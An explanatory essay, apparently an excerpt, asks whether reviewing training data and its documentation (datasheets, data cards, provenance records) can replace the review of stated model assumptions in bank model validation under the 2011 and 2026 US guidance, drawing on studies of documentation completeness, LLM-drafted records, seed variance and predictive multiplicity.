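# Can a review of training data replace a review of model assumptions?

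## What does a bank validator review, and what is missing when the model is learned from data?

Banks use models to make decisions such as whom to lend to and how much capital to hold against losses. A model here is a method that uses statistical or economic theory to turn input data into a numerical estimate. In model validation, a validator who is independent of the developers judges whether the model is fit for its intended use.

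Much of that work concerns assumptions. A stated assumption is a written condition that must hold, at least roughly, for the model's output to be right. The developers of a classical model can write down most of these conditions, and a validator can go through the list and challenge them. In a learned model, an algorithm fits the rules from data, and no developer writes them down. The list of stated assumptions is then very short, and the question is whether a review of the training data can make up for the missing ones.

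### A scorecard and its assumptions

Take an invented lender that wants to know how likely an applicant for a personal loan is to default, which it defines as missing three payments within a year. Its developers have the records of 20,000 loans that the lender made between 2021 and 2023. They pick three facts about each borrower: *D*, the percentage of monthly income that goes on debt; *M*, the number of payments missed in the two years before the loan; and *Y*, the years in the current job. They fit a logistic regression, a standard formula for yes-or-no outcomes, and get

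ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = −4 + 0.03*D* + 0.8*M* − 0.1*Y*

where *p* is the probability of default. An applicant who spends 40% of her income on debt, has missed one payment and has held her job for five years comes to −4 + 1.2 + 0.8 − 0.5 = −2.5, which is a probability of about 7.6%. Without the missed payment she would come to −3.3, or about 3.6%. Lenders usually turn such weights into whole-number points that a clerk can add up, hence the name "scorecard".

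Only the four numbers in the formula came out of the data. People chose the rest, and their choices amount to a list of assumptions:

1. Every missed payment multiplies the odds of default by the same factor (about 2.2), whether it is the first or the fourth, and whatever the borrower's other debts.
2. Next year's applicants resemble the borrowers of 2021–2023.
3. People whom the lender turned down in those years would have repaid as well as accepted borrowers with the same *D*, *M* and *Y*.
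4. Three missed payments in a year is a good stand-in for the losses that the lender cares about.
5. Staff and credit bureaus record the three inputs in the same way now as they did then.

A validator can challenge each of these assumptions because someone wrote them down. To test the constant factor of 2.2, she groups the old loans by number of missed payments and compares the default rate in each group with the formula's. The assumption about rejected applicants is harder to test because the lender has no repayment records for people it never lent to. She might ask the lender to approve a small random sample of applicants it would normally refuse, or to be careful with scores near the cutoff.

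Most items on the list are about the development sample, which is the data the bank used to build the model. They concern whether new applicants resemble old ones, the missing records of rejected applicants, and whether the data was recorded consistently. A validator who reviews assumptions properly has therefore always had to review data as well.

### Conceptual soundness in the 2011 guidance

For fifteen years, the main US text on model validation was the Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), which bankers call SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve issued it with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The guidance included assumptions in its definition of a model, which was a quantitative method that applies "theories, techniques, and assumptions" to turn input data into quantitative estimates.

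The Federal Reserve split validation into three core elements. Outcomes analysis compares the model's estimates with what later happened, for instance by checking how many of the applicants with a 7.6% chance of default on the scorecard did default. Ongoing monitoring checks for changes in customers, products or markets that would require a new model. The third element is an evaluation of conceptual soundness, much of which a validator can do before there are any results. She assesses the quality of the model's design and construction, and reviews the documentation and evidence behind the chosen methods and variables. She checks that the developers' judgment was well informed and consistent with published research and sound industry practice.

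The Federal Reserve addressed data at the earlier stage of model development, listing "rigorous assessment of data quality and relevance" among the marks of a sound process, along with sound theory and a clear statement of purpose. For the scorecard, quality depends on whether the records show the right number of missed payments. Relevance depends on whether personal loans from 2021 have much bearing on the loans the bank will make next year, so even perfectly accurate records can be irrelevant. Developers were the first to be responsible for assessing the data, but validators had to cover inputs too, because the guidance required validation of every model component.

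It also required documentation detailed enough for someone unfamiliar with the model to understand how it operates, its limitations, and its key assumptions. A competent developer can meet that requirement for the scorecard in a few pages.

Suppose the lender replaces the scorecard with a common kind of learned model in credit, a set of several hundred small decision trees. An algorithm fits each tree to the errors of the trees before it. The lender no longer assumes that each missed payment multiplies the odds by 2.2, because the algorithm finds whatever shape fits best. The assumptions about the sample all remain, though, and they matter more than before. If only thirty of the 20,000 borrowers had missed four or more payments, the scorecard would handle the next such applicant by extending a trend from everyone else, while the trees may simply reproduce what those thirty people did. Even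 documentation that describes the fitting algorithm exactly can leave a newcomer with little idea of how the model treats a given applicant.

### What changed in April 2026

On 17 April 2026 the two agencies, joined by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), replaced the 2011 text. In the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, the agencies partly acknowledge the difficulty with the trees. Evaluating conceptual soundness now means assessing and documenting the model's design, construction and developmental testing, and the design includes "key modeling choices, assumptions, qualitative judgments, and data selection". A validator should therefore examine the choice of data as well as the assumptions.

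In the next sentence, the Federal Reserve places less emphasis on theory, writing that evaluating a model's theoretical construction "may be important for some models", while interpretability measures or benchmarking may be more practical for others. Interpretability measures estimate which inputs drove an output. Benchmarking means running a second model on the same cases and checking where the two disagree. A validator could use both on the tree model without assuming that it contains a theory of default.

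Both of these alternatives, though, examine the finished model rather than the data. The agencies include data selection among the things to assess and ask for a critical look at data quality and relevance during testing, but they do not offer data review as a replacement for the review of theory.

One part of the new text is also awkward to apply to learned models. The agencies say that a model's inherent risk rises with its complexity and with the "criticality or number of assumptions necessary". The scorecard has five written assumptions and the tree model has four, so a validator who only counted them would rate the tree model as safer on that criterion. The word "necessary" presumably also covers unwritten assumptions, which are harder to find.

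The Federal Reserve states that the guidance sets no enforceable standards and that failure to follow it will not bring supervisory criticism, although supervisors may still act on violations of law or on unsafe practices that stem from poor management of model risk. The agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the change to national banks, also rescinded the agency's 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring models, such as the scorecard.

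### The systems that the guidance leaves out

The April guidance covers the tree model but not general-purpose models. A general-purpose model is a learned model, usually a large language model, built for many uses that the developer doesn't fix in advance. A bank might use one to read loan applications and draft credit memos. The agencies excluded generative AI (systems that produce text or other content) and agentic AI (systems that take actions with some independence) as "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks are to rely on their general risk management and governance for these systems.

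The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for the agency's bank examiners, closed part of the gap on 4 November. Its title is the US government's new term for artificial intelligence. The OCC considers the framework more applicable to generative and agentic systems, since the April principles already cover the others. Two of its sixteen components are relevant here.

According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, some established principles of model risk management "may be instructive" for AI systems. A bank may adapt the scope, frequency and independence of the work to the system, for reasons that include how quickly the system changes and whether it gives the same answer twice. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) adds that a one-time validation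 may therefore not be enough for a system whose behaviour changes with a new prompt or a vendor's update.

The other is data governance, which, according to Morrison Foerster, may address data quality, lineage and representativeness throughout the system's life. Lineage is the traceable path of data from their source through every change to their final use. Representativeness is how closely a dataset resembles the population on which the bank will use the model. These terms suit a review of training data, but it is not clear that they apply to training data here. The firm's summary also mentions data provided to the system and data generated by its use, such as prompts, outputs and logs. This reads most naturally as the bank's own data, and the summary does not mention the text on which an outside developer trained the model. "Provenance" is also among the factors for rating a system's risk,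 but the National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* explains it as where the system came from, including whether the bank relies on its own model or a third party's. A provenance record for a dataset would instead show where the data came from, who made them and under what terms.

The framework creates no requirements either. Steptoe notes that it contains no new supervisory expectations and that the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. But in June, CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the OCC and the Federal Reserve were asking banks in routine examinations to map their use of AI in areas such as lending and sanctions screening.

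More may follow, since the OCC announced in April that the agencies would "in the near future" publish a request for information on model risk management and banks' use of AI. They do not appear to have published it. In June, CNA still described the request as planned, and Steptoe's mid-November summary of the regulatory background does not mention it. The FDIC has issued a separate request, covered in FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*, but it concerns examinations of banks' information technology.

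### How a general-purpose model gets its behaviour

The scorecard's data was one table of 20,000 loans, but a general-purpose model goes through several kinds of training, each with different data.

Pretraining is the first and largest stage. The developer assembles a corpus, a body of text that can run to trillions of tokens. A token is the unit of text that a language model processes, on average about three quarters of an English word. Given a stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its penalty is −ln(*q*), where *q* is the probability it gave to the token that came next. After "the borrower missed two", a model that gave "payments" a probability of 60% incurs a penalty of 0.51, and one that gave it 5% incurs 3.0. An algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of internal numbers that determine its output, to lower the penalty, and repeats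 this across the corpus. The developers write down the penalty and the layout of the network, but nothing about borrowers.

Fine-tuning is training after pretraining, on a smaller dataset chosen to change how the model behaves. A bank might collect 5,000 customer complaints, have staff write the correct summary of each, and train the model to produce those summaries. The arithmetic is often the same as in pretraining, but somebody picked the fine-tuning examples for a purpose and could in principle explain the choice.

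To create preference data, a person or another model sees two answers to the same question and marks the better one. Developers commonly train a separate scoring model on many such pairs, assuming that the probability of preferring answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(*s*A − *s*B)), where *s*A and *s*B are the two scores. If A scores one point higher than B, it should be preferred about 73% of the time. This is the same logistic curve as in the scorecard, applied to the quality of an answer instead of the risk of a borrower. Some developers skip the scoring model and train the language model on the pairs directly.

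Reinforcement learning trains the model on its own attempts. The model writes an answer, something scores it, and the algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score can come from a scoring model built on preference data or from a mechanical check, such as whether a program passes its tests. A dataset review is harder to apply here because the text the model trains on does not exist until training is under way, and it changes as the model changes. A reviewer can read only the tasks and the scoring rule in advance.

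### The proposal

When a bank uses a general-purpose model to read loan applications, the validator has almost nothing from the scorecard's list to challenge. The model's developer chose no definition of default, drew no sample of applicants, and may never have thought about lending. The model will still treat some applications as more worrying than others.

The proposal is to give the validator the data instead. If a model learned its behavior from examples, a reviewer who knows what the examples contain, where they came from and whom they leave out should know the model's assumptions indirectly. Dataset documentation, which includes datasheets, data cards, provenance records and similar descriptions, would replace the developers' list of assumptions.

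The scorecard gives some support to the idea that data review can replace a review of assumptions, since most of its assumptions were about data. But the scorecard also came with a formula. A validator who learned that the lender's records undercounted missed payments could see that the error would enter through *M*, and could estimate its effect on an applicant's score. For data review to do the same job on a learned model, she needs another way to predict the model's behavior from facts about the data.

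## What do datasheets, data cards and provenance records tell a reviewer?

To predict a model's behaviour from its data, a validator needs facts about the data. She can find some of them in the files, but for others, such as who collected the data and what they threw away, she usually depends on a description by the people who made the dataset. Researchers have proposed several formats for that description, intended mostly for other researchers and engineers.

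### The main formats

The best-known format is the datasheet. Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018), in *Datasheets for Datasets*, borrowed the idea from electronics, where manufacturers supply a component with a sheet of its characteristics. They wrote seven groups of questions for dataset creators, covering motivation, composition, collection, cleaning and labelling, uses, distribution, and maintenance. Creators answer in free text and skip questions that don't apply. Gebru and colleagues did not intend the questions as a checklist, and they warned that a datasheet is only useful if its writers are forthcoming.

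One of the questions comes close to addressing an assumption behind the scorecard. If a dataset is a sample, its creators should state whether it represents the larger set it came from and, in the wording that *A Capability Maturity Model for Urban Dataset Meta-data* (2024) reprints, "how this representativeness was validated/verified". But a bank also needs to know whether the sample resembles the customers on whom it will use the model, and the creators of a public dataset can't know who those customers will be.

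Bender and Friedman proposed data statements in 2018 for datasets of text and speech. They worried that a system trained on one group's language may fail on another's, so a data statement covers who the speakers or writers were, which variety of the language they used, and who annotated the text. Pushkarna, Zaldivar and Kjartansson, at Google, introduced Data Cards in 2022. These give an overview first and then more detail, so that people with different expertise can use the same document. The most detailed level is for the human decisions and assumptions that nobody could recover from the data itself.

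*Croissant* (Akhtar, Benjelloun and colleagues, 2024) presents a machine-readable format for describing datasets. It builds on Schema.org, a vocabulary that websites use to label their content for search engines. A Croissant file has four layers, which cover general facts (such as name and version), the files, their structure, and what the fields mean for machine learning. Jain, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI*, say the format is meant to make datasets easier to find, move between tools and reproduce. An extension adds fields on matters such as annotation, known biases and sensitive information. A program can check whether someone has filled in these fields, but not whether the entries are true.

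Provenance standards are narrower. PROV, which the World Wide Web Consortium published in 2013, links files to the steps that produced them and to the people or programs responsible for each step. A PROV record for a set of customer complaints might show that an analyst drew it from the bank's complaints log with a particular script in March, but it need not include her reasons. An official standard for documentation in general may also emerge. *Toward Reusability of AI Models Using Dynamic Updates of AI Documentation* (2026) uses a "zero draft" of September 2025, an early proposal from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology with separate templates for datasets and models.

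### A datasheet for 20,000 complaints

Suppose a bank wants to fine-tune a language model to sort customer complaints into urgent and routine. Its team collects 20,000 old complaints, has staff label them, and writes a short datasheet.

| Question | The team's answer | What a validator can check |
|---|---|---|
| Why did you create the dataset? | To train a model that flags urgent complaints | Little: this is the team's word |
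| How many items does it have? | 20,000 complaints, with no duplicates | All of it, by counting and searching |
| Is it a sample, and is it representative? | A random sample of the 64,000 written complaints from 2023 to 2025 | Most of it, against the complaints log |
| What is missing? | Telephone complaints, because transcripts were too poor | That they are missing, but not easily why |
| How did you clean the data? | We removed names and account numbers | Any names left behind, though a search may miss some |
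| Who labelled it, and how? | Two experienced complaint handlers, who followed a written guide | The guide and a sample of labels, but not how carefully they worked |
| Did customers know? | Yes, our privacy notice covers this use | The notice, but not whether customers read it |
| What should nobody use it for? | Deciding compensation | Nothing: this is the team's judgment |

These checks can be powerful. If mortgage complaints make up 17% of the log but 9% of the dataset, the team did not draw the sample the way it described, because a random sample of 20,000 would rarely miss the true share by more than half a percentage point. To check the labels, the validator might label 200 complaints herself and disagree with the team on 30. That is a 15% disagreement rate, with a plausible range of about 10% to 20%, or 2,000 to 4,000 labels across the dataset. She wouldn't know whose labels were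 right, but she would know that people in the bank interpret "urgent" differently.

Nearly all of this depends on the bank having the complaints log and the staff on hand. If another company downloaded the same 20,000 complaints, its validator could count the rows and reread the labels, but she would have to take on trust how the complaints were sampled and what was left out. Anyone who describes someone else's data has the same problem. *MT-Adapted Datasheets for Datasets* (2020), a version of the datasheet for machine translation data, was meant for experts who had not made the datasets. It leaves out the whole section on cleaning and labelling because those experts would most likely know nothing about how that work was done.

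### How complete are real records?

Rondina, Vetrò and De Martin, in *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025, first published in 2023), checked the download pages of 100 popular datasets, 25 from each of four public repositories, for several dozen pieces of information. Most of these came from the datasheet questions. Very few pages had more than half of the information that applied to them.

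About 92% of the pages described the items in the dataset, and 95% described tasks people had already used it for. Only 39% covered sampling, cleaning or labelling, 19% gave the collection period, and 2% named a use to avoid. Of the 38 datasets about people, roughly 5% came with any information on consent.

*Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (Yang, Liang and Zou, 2024) analyses a much larger set of 7,433 dataset cards, which are the description pages on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models and datasets. Among the 100 most downloaded datasets, 86% of the cards had every section that the site suggests, compared with 7.9% among datasets with no downloads. The section on considerations for using the data had the least content. A card can have text under every heading and still omit most of the details that a datasheet would include, so the 86% does not necessarily contradict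 Rondina and colleagues' results, which also covered popular Hugging Face datasets.

These figures are a few years old, but newer studies find much the same pattern. *AdaQE-CG* (Zhang, Sattari and colleagues, 2026) collected 6,481 dataset cards from Hugging Face in August 2025 and used a language model to sort their contents into a fixed template. The cards covered technical details most fully and contained little about privacy, legal matters or limitations. The sample probably makes documentation on Hugging Face look better than it is, because it included only datasets with an associated scientific paper.

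The most detailed recent count is in *CroissantMiner* (Arda, Yavuz and colleagues, 2026), which checked 602 papers that introduce datasets for the information that belongs in each of 30 Croissant fields. On average, the papers had 64% of it. Of the 102 papers whose entries people checked by hand, all described intended uses and 95% mentioned limitations, which is better than the download pages. But only 26% gave the collection period, 43% described the annotators, and 13% explained how they dealt with missing data. A credit validator would ask about the collection period and missing data straight away, because the scorecard's assumptions about future and rejected applicants depend on them. Only 24% of these papers stated a licence, partly because authors often put it on the download page instead.

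A complete record may also be wrong. For *A Large-Scale Audit of Dataset Licensing and Attribution in AI* (Longpre and colleagues, 2024), the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of legal experts and machine learning researchers, traced more than 1,800 text datasets to their original sources. They compared the licences there with those on popular hosting sites. The sites omitted the licence for more than 70% of the datasets, and more than half of the licences they did list were wrong. A licence is among the easiest facts in a datasheet to check, since it is normally written down somewhere. There is no obvious reason to expect more accurate answers about cleaning or consent, which a reviewer cannot compare with an original.

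Kadasi, Kondam and colleagues (2025), in *Model Hubs and Beyond*, found something similar with model cards, which describe finished models. They examined 500 popular models that classify text as positive, negative or neutral, and concluded that about 88% of the authors overstated their models' performance. Only about 15% disclosed the training data. Overstating performance is more tempting than misdescribing a dataset, so the 88% figure may not apply to dataset records, but it is a reason to be cautious about anything in a record that only its author could know.

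### Records written by language models

A language model might fill in the records if people won't. Arda and colleagues tested how well this works. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 draft the 30 fields for each of the 102 papers. Then 22 volunteers compared the drafts with the papers, with at least three ratings per entry, and the corrected entries became the reference answers. The team used 88 of the papers to test 24 systems. They scored the short factual fields with fixed rules and the longer ones with another language model, which gave half marks for near misses.

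The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reading each paper once from start to finish, scored 0.709 out of 1. Systems that split the work among several steps or specialised prompts did worse, partly because they left more fields empty when the papers contained the information. Most of the errors that volunteers marked in the original drafts were incomplete answers or answers in the wrong field, and under 10% were inventions. However, Arda and colleagues warn that models tend to fill in a field even when the paper lacks the information. This may be the worst kind of error for a validator, because an empty field would have prompted her to ask about it.

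The score itself is somewhat unreliable. On 200 harder entries, the model that did the scoring agreed with human raters 71.5% of the time, and it was usually more lenient when they disagreed. In a side experiment on ten papers, the reference answers started from drafts by GPT-5.4 instead. GPT-5.4's own score rose from 0.673 to 0.930, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell from 0.824 to 0.634. Human checkers seem to accept plausible drafts that they would not have written themselves, and a bank employee who signs off a machine-written datasheet would presumably do the same.

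How a dataset card is rated also depends on who judges it. Zhang and colleagues compared cards from their own system with cards prepared by trained annotators. Two language models used as judges rated the system's cards above the annotators' on all five of the study's measures, including accuracy and usefulness, while two groups of human evaluators did the reverse on all five.

When the paper and web page have nothing on a topic, their system also looks for similar datasets and composes an entry from those datasets' cards, which should alarm a validator. The designers bar it from doing this for facts such as contact details, and they label the borrowed entries. But they allow it for limitations and intended uses, and in their example model card, the licence entry is borrowed. A borrowed entry describes what datasets or models of that kind are usually like, so a reviewer can't learn from it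 how this one differs, and may not realise that if someone has removed the label.

*MetaGAI* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found across 2,541 test cases that models that fill in more of the card tend to be less faithful to the source. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (Toma, Grewal and Bezemer, 2026) reported better results with model cards. Of 48 machine-written cards, 54% were entirely correct, and the rest typically had one inaccurate section. But the study chose popular models that already had long cards, and quality depended heavily on whether the model had a paper.

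A different approach is to describe the data directly. *AutoDDG* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) generates descriptions of tables and evaluates them partly by how faithful they are to the data. Such descriptions could help with the complaints, for example by summarising which products appear in them, but they can't recover the missing telephone calls.

### Why fields stay empty

Writing a good record takes time, and the person who writes it is rarely the one who benefits. *Less Is More?* (2026) cites dataset providers' lack of time and incentives as a reason to generate descriptions from little more than a title. Toma and colleagues make the same point about model developers. A team that admits to careless labelling may also put off users, while leaving the field blank usually does the team no harm.

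It is also unclear who reads datasheets. In *Datasheets Aren't Enough*, Winata, Anugraha and colleagues (2025) report that dataset users seldom consult them, largely because the answers are open-ended and contain no quality measures that users could compare. They propose scoring datasets against written rubrics on ten dimensions instead. In *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements*, Peng, Heyn and Horkoff (2025) suggest another reader, the software engineer who has to specify what a system must do. They found a good deal that such an engineer could use in ten datasheets and ten model cards, but also repetition and uneven detail, even though they had looked for high-quality examples.

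Requirements help with some of this. Rondina and colleagues noticed that information was nearly universal on repositories whose upload forms included a field for it and nearly absent elsewhere. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, requires every 2026 dataset submission to include a Croissant file with the responsible-AI fields. According to Arda and colleagues, 16% of surveyed authors had trouble submitting the year before, mainly with hosting their data and producing the Croissant file. A bank is in a better position than a public repository because the validator is an obvious reader and can refuse to approve a model until the team answers her questions, though she can't require answers from strangers who posted a dataset online.

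### The case for writing a record that nobody reads

Defenders of datasheets can reply that much of the benefit comes from writing them. Gebru and colleagues recommend that dataset creators read all the questions before collecting any data, and note that doing so may lead them to change their process. The complaints team might have seen the question about missing data in time to pay for better transcripts, which would have improved the dataset even if nobody had ever read the datasheet.

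This is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. Gebru and colleagues do not compare datasets made with and without a datasheet. Their two worked examples describe datasets that already existed, which they chose largely because the creators had documented them well, so the examples can't show that the questions changed anything. Popular datasets have fuller records, but this is also weak evidence, because popularity is a poor measure of quality and a careful team would probably produce both a better dataset and a better record.

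Comparing datasets submitted before and after the NeurIPS requirement might provide a better test. But authors can fill in the file just before the deadline, when it is too late to change how they collected the data. And if a language model fills it in from the finished paper, the authors may never have considered the questions.

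## Can a description of data do the work of a stated assumption?

Even if a team fills in every field of a datasheet accurately, the validator may be able to use it for only some of the things she did with the scorecard's assumptions.

### What a validator does with an assumption

A stated assumption does four jobs in a review:

1. It gives the validator a condition that must hold for the output to be right.
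2. She can test that condition without running the model.
3. If the condition fails, she can work out what happens to the output.
4. She can tell which uses of the model fall outside it.

Option pricing is a good place to see all of this. A call option is the right to buy a share at a fixed price on a fixed date, and it is "at the money" when the fixed price equals today's price. Volatility is the standard deviation of the share's yearly return. If volatility is 20%, a share that costs 100 today will end the year between roughly 80 and 120 about two-thirds of the time. Leaving out interest and dividends, an at-the-money option is worth about

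0.4 × price × volatility × √time

with time in years. The 0.4 comes from the bell curve. Assume that the change in the share price has an average of zero and a standard deviation of price × volatility × √time. The holder collects the change when it is positive and lets the option lapse when it is negative. Counting the negative half as zero, the average of a bell curve is its standard deviation divided by √(2π), or about 0.4 of it.

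A validator can work out on paper how much a wrong volatility assumption would cost a bank. If a share trades at 100, a bank that assumes 20% volatility values a one-year option on it at 0.4 × 100 × 0.20 × √1 = 8. If volatility is really 25%, the option is worth 10, so a bank that sold 50,000 of them at 8 undercharged by 100,000 in total. Each further point of volatility adds 0.4 to the loss per option, and the same mistake costs twice as much on a four-year option, because √4 is 2.

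She can also test the 20% without opening the bank's pricing system, by measuring how much the share price has moved. A year of daily prices gives an estimate with a standard error of about 0.9 percentage points, so a measured 25% would be very hard to attribute to chance. That would be a serious challenge to the assumption, but not a conclusive one, because she has measured past volatility and the assumption is about future volatility.

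The limits on use are also clear, because the rule is for a fixed price equal to today's price. Nobody should use it to value the right to buy the same share at 150. In its 2026 guidance, the Federal Reserve warns that using a model beyond its intended purpose adds uncertainty and risk, and suggests further analysis before a bank does so. A bank with written assumptions can at least tell when it needs that analysis.

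### "38% of the text comes from forums"

Suppose the bank wants to draft credit memos with a general-purpose model whose datasheet includes the line "38% of the text comes from forums."

Anyone who has the corpus can easily test the line. A validator could draw 1,000 documents at random, count those from forums, and estimate their share to within about three percentage points, which is at least as good as her test of volatility. But she would learn only whether the description is accurate, whereas her test of volatility gave her evidence about whether the option price was right.

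The line doesn't state a condition for the memos to be sound. Nobody has claimed that they will be sound if forums supply 38% of the text and unsound if forums supply 28%. The validator may suspect that a model trained on so much forum text will repeat folk beliefs about credit scores. She may be right, but the line doesn't make that claim, so she would need other evidence to support it.

She also can't work out what follows if the line is wrong. If the true share is 28%, there is no formula for calculating how ten percentage points of forum text would change a credit memo. The developer could train a second model on the corrected mixture and compare the two, but that could cost as much as training the first, and it requires running the model. Measured relationships between corpora and behaviour might partly fill the gap, but experiments would have to show whether they do.

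The line also sets no limits on how the model is used. A reader can't tell from it whether the model is suitable for credit memos.

Statements about what is missing from a corpus seem to be more useful to a validator than statements about proportions. If a datasheet states that the corpus contains no text from after March 2025, she can infer that the model did not learn about a June 2025 lending rule from it, and that the bank must supply the rule some other way. A model is unlikely to have learned a specific fact that appears nowhere in its training data, while what it learns from text that is present depends on the rest of the data.

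### What a summary leaves open

Training can be written as

*f* = *A*(*D*, *s*)

where *f* is the finished model, *D* is now the training data and not the scorecard's debt figure, *A* is the algorithm with all its settings, and *s* is the random seed. The seed is a number that fixes the chance elements of training, such as the parameters' starting values and the order of the examples.

A reviewer with a datasheet has a summary of *D*, but not *D* itself or *s*. Many other datasets would have the same summary. She can use it to support a claim about the model's behaviour only if the claim would hold for nearly every model that *A* could produce from those datasets, whatever the seed. If behaviour varies widely among these models, she can't tell which of them the bank has.

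Two datasets with the same summary can produce different models. Suppose that in each of two sets of 20,000 loans, 5% of borrowers defaulted and 20% had missed an earlier payment. A short datasheet would be identical for the two. In the first set, 15% of the borrowers with a missed payment defaulted, compared with 2.5% of the others. In the second, the rate was 5% in both groups. A model trained on the first set will learn that a missed payment multiplies the odds of default by almost seven, while a model trained on the second will learn to ignore missed payments.

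The team could fix this by listing the default rate for each group, and for some models a complete fix exists. For example, an ordinary linear regression might predict the loss on a loan from the scorecard's three inputs. Thirteen numbers determine its fitted formula exactly: the averages of the four variables, the variances of the three inputs, and the six covariances, which measure how each pair of variables moves together. A reviewer who has these numbers can calculate the formula without the loan data. The calculation involves no chance, so it has no seed.

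The option rule needs even less information, because a share's whole price history enters it through a single number, volatility. The validator knows this from the theory behind the rule. For a large neural network, nobody knows of a comparable short list. The makers of a datasheet choose fields that seem informative, but no theory guarantees that the network's behaviour depends on the data only through those fields. This is the basic reason the forum line can't do what the volatility assumption does.

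How much it matters in practice depends on how far behaviour really varies, first across seeds and then across similar datasets.

### Same data, different seeds

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data, meaning examples from the same source that weren't used in training. These models may behave differently on data from other sources, and the data can't determine which one training produces.

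The problem also occurs outside neural networks. D'Amour and colleagues give the example of a textbook epidemic model. Suppose each infected person infects 0.3 others a day and stays infectious for ten days. Early infections then grow at a rate of 0.3 − 1/10 = 0.2 a day. If each person infects 0.7 others a day but recovers after two days, the rate is 0.7 − 1/2, which is also 0.2. The early case counts look the same, yet about 30% of the population is infected at the peak of the first epidemic and less than 5% at the peak of the second. Because this model's equations are written down, an epidemiologist can see that the case counts don't determine the infectious period, and can get it from studies of patients. With a learned model, a reviewer may not know what the data didn't determine.

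For language models, the researchers trained BERT, then a widely used model, five times on the same text from Wikipedia and books, changing only the seed. They then fine-tuned each copy 20 times to rate how similar two sentences are. All 100 models did about equally well on the standard test, where their ratings had correlations of 0.87 to 0.90 with human ratings. The researchers also checked, for a range of jobs, whether the models rated a sentence like "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a man is walking" than to "a woman is walking". The correlation between this tendency and the share of women in each occupation in the United States ranged from 0.3 in some models to 0.7 in others, and had little to do with accuracy.

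A reviewer could have read all the training text and still not known which of these models training would produce. The result therefore counts against reviewing the data themselves as well as reviewing a description of them.

BERT is old and small by current standards. A later study, *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), examined models that predict the next token, as today's general-purpose models do. It covered five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds for each size, all trained on the same corpus of 300 billion tokens. Training was stable in most respects. Average accuracy was similar across seeds of the same size, and the models went through the same learning phases at about the same time.

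Individual answers were less stable. The researchers compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two models agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. By the end of training it was about 0.5. If each question has four options and answers are spread evenly among them, two models with that kappa give the same answer about 62% of the time. These models were often wrong. Larger models would presumably agree more, because two models that both answer correctly give the same answer. That reasoning doesn't apply to a credit memo, which has no single correct wording and often no single correct emphasis.

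Two of the ten largest models also performed clearly worse than the rest, after sudden jumps in their training error. A reviewer could not have identified these two from a datasheet, because the other eight had the same data. The training log would have shown the jumps, which is an argument for asking developers for training records as well as data records.

A bank buys or builds one finished model, whose seed is already fixed, and the validator can test that model directly. Seeds matter when she has to draw conclusions from the data alone, or when a developer retrains the model. A second version trained on the same data with a different seed would have an identical datasheet, but she couldn't assume that her findings about the first version still applied.

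### Credit models that disagree about the same person

A lender's practical worry is that equally good models would treat the same applicant differently. Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021), in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, tested this on two public credit datasets. They trained 500 small neural networks on each, changing only the random seed, and repeatedly compared 24 drawn at random. On records of Taiwanese credit card customers, accuracy stayed close to 82%, but for 8.2% of the test cases at least two of the 24 networks disagreed. On a German credit dataset, this happened for 57% of the test cases.

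The German result is an outlier, which the researchers attribute to the small dataset of only 800 training records. The measure is also strict, because it counts a person when even one of the 24 networks gives a different result from the rest. Two networks picked at random would differ on fewer people.

In a second experiment, Black and colleagues removed one training record at a time. This alone made the networks' predictions differ on 26% of the German test cases and 3% of the Taiwanese ones. Removing a record would change the row count in a datasheet for the German data by one, and almost nothing else. Two networks trained on the German data also typically shared fewer than two of the five inputs that mattered most to each prediction. That is awkward for a validator who turns to interpretability measures because the model has no theory for her to review.

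Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, come closer to the case of many datasets that share one summary. They drew records at random from a training set, with repeats allowed, to imitate fresh samples from the same population, and trained a model on each sample. For every person in the test data, they estimated the chance that two such models would agree on that person's prediction, which can range from about 0.5 to 1.

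When Cooper and colleagues trained 101 models on COMPAS, a public dataset for predicting whether US defendants will reoffend, roughly half of the people scored below 0.7. Nearly a quarter scored about 0.5, so their outcome depended on which draw the developer happened to use. These models were random forests, which combine many decision trees, but the same pattern appeared with logistic regression, the scorecard's own method. All 100 regressions made the same prediction for one defendant, but they split evenly on another. On a census dataset, by contrast, most people scored above 0.9.

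These draws probably understate the problem for a reviewer with only a datasheet, because they all reuse the same records. Two datasets that share only a description could differ much more than these draws do.

Models can disagree even when they are trained on the same data and chance plays no part. In *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019) define "predictive multiplicity" as near-equally accurate models making conflicting predictions. They measure it in two ways. Ambiguity is the share of people whose prediction would change under at least one competing model, and discrepancy is the largest share whose prediction would change under a single competing model. On COMPAS, among simple linear models within one percentage point of the best error rate, ambiguity was 44% and discrepancy 17%. Across eight datasets on reoffending and missed court dates, ambiguity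 ranged from 4% to 53%.

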